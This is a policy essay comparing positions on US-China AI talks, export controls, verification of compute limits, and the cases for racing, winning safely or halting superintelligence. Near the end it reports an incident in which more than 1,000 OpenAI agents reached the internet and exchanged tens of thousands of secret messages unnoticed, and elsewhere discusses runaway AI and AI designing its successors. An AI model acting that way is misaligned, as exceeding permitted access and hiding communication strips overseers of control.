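PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Americans raised China's "misuse of AI" while the Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure." Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the mismatch to who attended. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. If so, America did have leverage in 2024, because the Chinese badly wanted something that Washington would not trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can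 cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that both delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts. Beall's designated counterparts would help with this, but more pressure would not.

The meeting said to have yielded "nothing" did end without a joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But later in 2024 the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the dialogue for that agreement.

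Beall says that Trump now has leverage over "the inputs China needs to reach the frontier," chiefly chips, and should use it. But export controls give him leverage only if they depend on what China does. Under the competition floor, they tighten whatever Beijing decides, so its access to chips would be the same whether it agreed or refused. To use them as leverage, Trump would have to offer to loosen them, or at least to stop tightening them. That trade is "chips for safety," which Singer says Washington should reject now, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks, and Beall's own insistence on tightening them also rules out the trade.

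He could reply that the pressure has already brought the Chinese to the table, and that mutual threat will keep them there. This is a better argument, but it leaves Trump with less leverage than the op-ed's title suggests. It also assumes that Beijing will tolerate everything above the floor. Beall wants to restrict open-source models and cloud services, but Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar who favors cooperation on loss of control, has warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason for such restrictions, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

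### Cheating and verification

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would cheat. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control, the same precedent Beall invokes. American companies would obey an agreement because the law would require it, they say, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up, and that nobody could verify compliance because AI models are proprietary.

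Their argument is strong against a grand bargain but rather weak against a hotline. They assume Beijing would join an agreement only to gain an advantage over the United States. A runaway system would give China none, and a government gains little by secretly failing to contain its own AI. But if an agreement required either side to delay a more capable model, that side would have an incentive to cheat, and Beall offers no way to detect cheating.

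All his texts share that gap. In 2025 he made verification a condition without describing a method, and in 2026 he dropped the condition. He even explained in his FAR.AI talk why verification would be hard. Nuclear weapons require enrichment facilities and leave radiological traces, he said, while AGI needs chips, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have. He also said no treaty could bind a superintelligence once it had escaped. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation before the dangerous system existed.

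Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher who borrowed Beall's two races to argue for a deal against superintelligence, did suggest some tools. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), he proposed finding data centers by their enormous power consumption and putting location trackers on all AI chips. He said Trump could, if necessary, threaten cyberattacks on data centers that broke the rules. But power consumption and chip locations don't show whether a data center is answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. Beall's red line is AI that builds its successors, and inspectors would have to look inside laboratories, including American ones, to check for that. Beall has not said whether he would let Chinese inspectors, or anyone acceptable to Beijing, into Anthropic or OpenAI. Doing so would seem inconsistent with his efforts to keep American technology out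 of Chinese hands.

The two countries could coordinate usefully on some things without inspectors. Singer would start with sharing methods for testing models for extreme risks, including how to organize "red teams," which try to make a model misbehave. Each side would withhold its techniques for extracting sensitive data and any specialist knowledge, such as in biology, that could add to the danger. He notes that the Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Clark found similar to Anthropic's, so the two countries have results to compare. This is less demanding than Beall's minimum and supplies some of the specifics it lacks.

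### What the governments did next

The May summit gave Beall part of what he had asked for. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but did not give its scope. In an interview quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a protocol would "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." That addresses weaponization by terrorists and criminals, but not runaway AI, the other risk Bessent had named before the summit.

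A sentence about "shared AI risk" might also have hidden a disagreement over what the risk is. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September China's minister of state security listed six principal dangers of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. American negotiators will not count that as a shared risk. Before the two countries met that month, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking for a joint presidential statement on AI.

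On 26 September the governments agreed to formalize the dialogue, with a session planned for November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) also lists an emergency channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is the closest thing yet to a mechanism below Beall's floor, and it suits governments that don't trust each other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But a government can only report what it knows, and the first people to notice a misbehaving model will probably work in a laboratory. Thorbecke argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) for direct channels between companies and researchers too.

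In November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that after an "intelligence explosion," a sudden surge in AI's abilities, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Even so, it is better evidence for a mutual threat than anything Beall could cite in May.

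Chinese companies are approaching Beall's red line. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea." Even if the Party shares the worries published in its journal, the companies have not yet stopped this work, just as American laboratories have continued despite their own warnings.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails." Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, though jacquesthibs notes that the short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. That understanding and the 2024 one on nuclear weapons both concern the military questions that Beall raised with Moulton but left out of the competition floor. The two governments have announced no limits on superintelligence, which was Beall's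 reason for wanting a grand bargain.

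## How his position differs from racing and from pausing

Beall told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Americans should not be "techno-optimist" or "doomers." People who want to win the race to superintelligence agree with him about competing with China, while people who want to stop it agree with him about the risk of losing control of AI. Some AI companies argue that America should win safely. This sounds much like Beall's position, but it assumes that a careful company can have more control over AI than he thinks is possible.

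### The case for racing

Thomas Mahnken, the defense strategist who testified beside Beall, gave a cautious version of the case. In his written statement, Mahnken (2025) said America could fail either by "tak[ing] counsel of our fears" and slowing down until China overtook it, or by carelessly letting China keep taking its innovations and data. He called China a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions, so America would have to keep inventing and protect its inventions. He thought export controls were extremely important but not sufficient, because China would get better at making its own technology.

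Representative Dusty Johnson told the hearing that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values." When he asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, Mahnken answered, "Absolutely." Mahnken worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots worrying about all the things that could happen." When Representative Seth Moulton asked which norms an international agreement should contain, Mahnken replied that "we are so far from that at this point" because nobody knew how AI would develop. He wanted America to lead its allies toward a democratic approach.

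Mahnken was open to some regulation and told the committee that simply letting the free market rule would be a mistake. He did not discuss superintelligence, and his argument concerns Beall's first race, on which the two men largely agree. But uncertainty is a better reason to postpone detailed rules than to postpone discussing them. If AI's development is unpredictable, nobody can rule out a loss of control, and norms take years to negotiate.

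Representative Ritchie Torres wanted America to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project," which he described as a race against Nazi Germany. He said the superpower that reached artificial superintelligence first would "set the rules for the rest of the world." If he is right, the loser may never recover, and an authoritarian winner could make its rules permanent.

Torres and Beall agree that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but disagree about whether its makers would hold that power. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the premise they share. He calls it a "false narrative" that the first country to reach AGI will have it improve itself into something that rules the world.

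Torres's analogy also supports his case less than he supposed. By 1942, Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, so the Americans spent most of the Manhattan Project racing an opponent that had stopped trying. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, Torres may be asking America to run another race against a country that isn't competing. But America cannot be sure of China's plans, just as it could not be sure of Germany's during the war.

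By June 2026, American officials were making a more concrete case for racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jim Banks. He said China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead." Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even a six-day lead would matter, because America could use the time to find and fix holes in its software, whereas China, if it had the better model, could use the time to break in.

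Mast's argument is good, and Anthropic's Mythos, which can find unpatched software flaws, makes it easy to believe. But the argument assumes that a model does what its owner wants. It supports seeking a lead in AI that people can still direct, which Beall also wants, but it doesn't answer his reason for thinking that a race to build AI people can't direct is unwinnable.

### The case for winning safely

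In his written testimony, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement." He argued that winning is necessary because AI built in authoritarian countries will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism," but not enough because people can misuse AI and AI can do things its makers did not intend. He thought America could manage such unintended behavior at home but not in China.

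His best evidence concerned misuse. Anthropic asked an updated version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and R1 refused to answer four. One Claude model refused to answer 12 of them and another refused 13. The American safeguards were clearly better, although Claude still answered about half the questions. These results don't show that either country can control an AI with aims of its own.

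Clark also answered Johnson, saying that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, so safety had made the car market larger and would do the same for American AI. He said, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here." This is plausible for the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as a model that doesn't invent facts or leak their data. But governments eventually made seat belts compulsory, even though a seat belt protects the person who pays for it. If a laboratory lost control of an AI that was designing its own successor, the harm would fall on everyone, and few customers would pay extra to prevent it.

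Later in the same hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI should require compulsory outside checks. Clark replied that the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." He thought it was too early for compulsory testing but wanted agreed tests for national security risks within a year.

Clark and Beall supported similar policies in 2025. Both wanted stronger export controls, government testing and faster adoption of AI by the intelligence agencies. But Clark wanted America to be first to build what he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," which he thought possible by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall had said that nobody could reliably steer very advanced systems. If Beall is right, Clark's two conditions conflict, because the country that wins will not have got safety right.

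The companies have since become more cautious, at least in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to "pace the frontier," and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) calls the phrase "incredibly hollow," and it may prove to be. But if the phrase means what it appears to, the heads of three competing companies were asking for restraint that Beall had not asked for in his op-ed four months earlier.

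### The case for a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in detail what a halt would require. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence. Beall's argument doesn't include a numerical estimate of the risk, but they write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. They add that societies take strict precautions against disasters hundreds of times less likely.

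Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The main limit applies to training, and it depends on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and the coalition monitors the training.
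- Below 10²², developers can do as they like.

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, which it released in January 2025, so the agreement would ban training such a model again. People could keep using existing models. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a limit on training would not be enough by itself. The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

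To check compliance, governments would use supply-chain records, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections to look for existing chips, and would track new ones as they were made. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and would at first have continuous physical access.

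An H100 working at about half its peak speed performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so sixteen perform 8 × 10¹⁵. A hidden cluster at the 16-chip limit would therefore take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, but only about two weeks to pass the lower threshold. The limit would do much more to prevent large violations than small ones, which is good enough as long as dangerous models need a lot of computation to train. The ban on research would be harder to enforce because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

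Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would give up America's lead and might expose secrets to inspectors. They say that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less so.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) makes a more political case. Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, wants America to ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty on the principle of "trust but verify." He argues that research alone cannot solve the problem, because even if one scientist learned how to control superintelligence, another company or country could build it without using the solution. This warning applies to Beall's Manhattan Project for alignment, which would need some way to make everyone adopt its results.

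Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself," building a technology that could overpower every government, which is consistent with Beall's position. But Beall thinks verification is harder for AGI than for nuclear weapons, and Miotti does not. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, and that the largest data centers use as much power as small cities. He is probably right that nobody could hide a very large project today, but he concedes that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years. That possibility is another reason to open talks before an emergency.

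Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea of banning superintelligence to Congress in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked out how to reach the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. This incident supports Beall's first premise better than anything he cited in 2025.

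Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence permanently and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The government would also pursue international agreements. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

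The bill has two problems. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI. If it did, the bill would ban a product already on the market. The pause would also begin in America whether or not China agreed to anything. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they insist that a halt must cover every country.

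### Where they disagree

| Question | Racing | Winning safely | Halting | Beall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone win the superintelligence race? | Yes, according to Torres | Yes, if the winner also gets safety right | No | No, at least with present methods |
| Should frontier development slow now? | No | Clark did not ask for this in 2025; Amodei proposed pacing it in 2026 | Yes, it should stop | No |
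| Do export controls help or hinder a deal? | Help, if Bessent is right that China talks because America leads | Clark supports them but does not link them to a deal | Help; Miotti would use them for enforcement | Help, by giving America leverage |
| What should trigger talks with China? | Mahnken names no trigger; Bessent wants to talk from a position of strength | Clark names no trigger | The danger itself, before AI can automate AI research | In 2025, signs that uncontrollable systems were imminent; in 2026, nothing further |

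Beall and Miotti both support export controls, but they differ on when to apply them. Miotti would use them against countries that tried to build superintelligence, so a country could avoid them by complying. Beall would tighten them in any case. Export controls give China a reason to make its own chips, which a coalition would find harder to track than chips from the Western supply chain Miotti describes.

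### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American laboratory discovers that its models can design their own successors, and a Chinese laboratory is six months behind. In 2025 Anthropic was already testing for a similar ability by asking models to speed up the training of another model. Clark reported that Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of 200 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the updated R1 and 400 percent for an experienced human engineer. So a laboratory could probably tell in advance that its models were approaching this point, and its lead in automated research might be larger than its overall lead.

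Torres would presumably tell the laboratory to keep going. Six months of AI designing better AI could equal years of ordinary progress. Mahnken's second warning would matter more than usual, because a spy who copied the model could eliminate the lead overnight.

Clark would want the laboratory to deal with the safety problems before letting the model design anything, while the intelligence agencies found out what the Chinese laboratory could do. He told the committee that without such work "you will lose the race." He did not say what to do if the work took longer than six months. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, but Sanders's office says none of the leading companies has taken meaningful steps to back up such promises.

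Scher and colleagues would consider this already late, because they want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. They would stop the American laboratory at once and use the six months to negotiate with Beijing. Miotti would also threaten sanctions if the Chinese laboratory went ahead. Under the Sanders bill, which would not bind the Chinese laboratory, the Americans could go to prison for continuing, and if the model met the definition of superintelligence, the new agency would supervise its destruction.

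Beall's advice is clear on some points. The laboratory has reached his red line, so government experts should test the model and report to Congress. Washington should also tighten its chip controls and talk to Beijing, since even the cautious condition he set in 2025 has arguably been met.

But he does not say whether his red line would require the laboratory to stop using the model for research during the tests. If it would, and the tests take four months while China keeps working, America's lead shrinks to two months. He also does not say whether Washington should tell Beijing what the laboratory has found. A warning might make the Chinese more careful, but it would also reveal that automated research works. Nor does he say what he would ask the Chinese laboratory to do. His answers would show whether he is closer to Clark or to MIRI.

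### The objections from each side

Racers object that talks with China invite delay and cheating. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expects that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith about AI safety. Beall can reply that his talks would be narrow, that America would keep competing during them, and that neither country wants a runaway system. This is a good reply, because talks cannot delay American companies if they impose no requirements on them, and McGuire himself recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

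However, that is very close to the competition floor, and someone who favors racing could support it without believing in Beall's second race. If the talks turned to limits on models, the objection would apply again.

The pausers' objection is harder for Beall to answer. They can say that unrestrained competition above the floor will lead to the systems he fears, since the two races use much of the same technology. He could give three replies based on his texts. The first is that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, so America would not be safe if it stopped and China continued. This reply is an argument against the Sanders bill, but not against Miotti or MIRI, who want both countries to stop.

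He could also argue that selling and using AI doesn't necessarily make it more capable, though he wants unrestrained competition on models too. Beall (2026) proposes a lasting framework on runaway risk that could include limits on models, but he does not ask for them.

If he did, he would face a difficult choice. Both countries could stop on the same day, which would preserve America's lead, but Beijing would have little reason to accept permanent second place. Or both could accept the same ceiling, as Scher and colleagues propose, and China would catch up. The AGI treaty that Beall wanted in 2025 would have raised the same problem.
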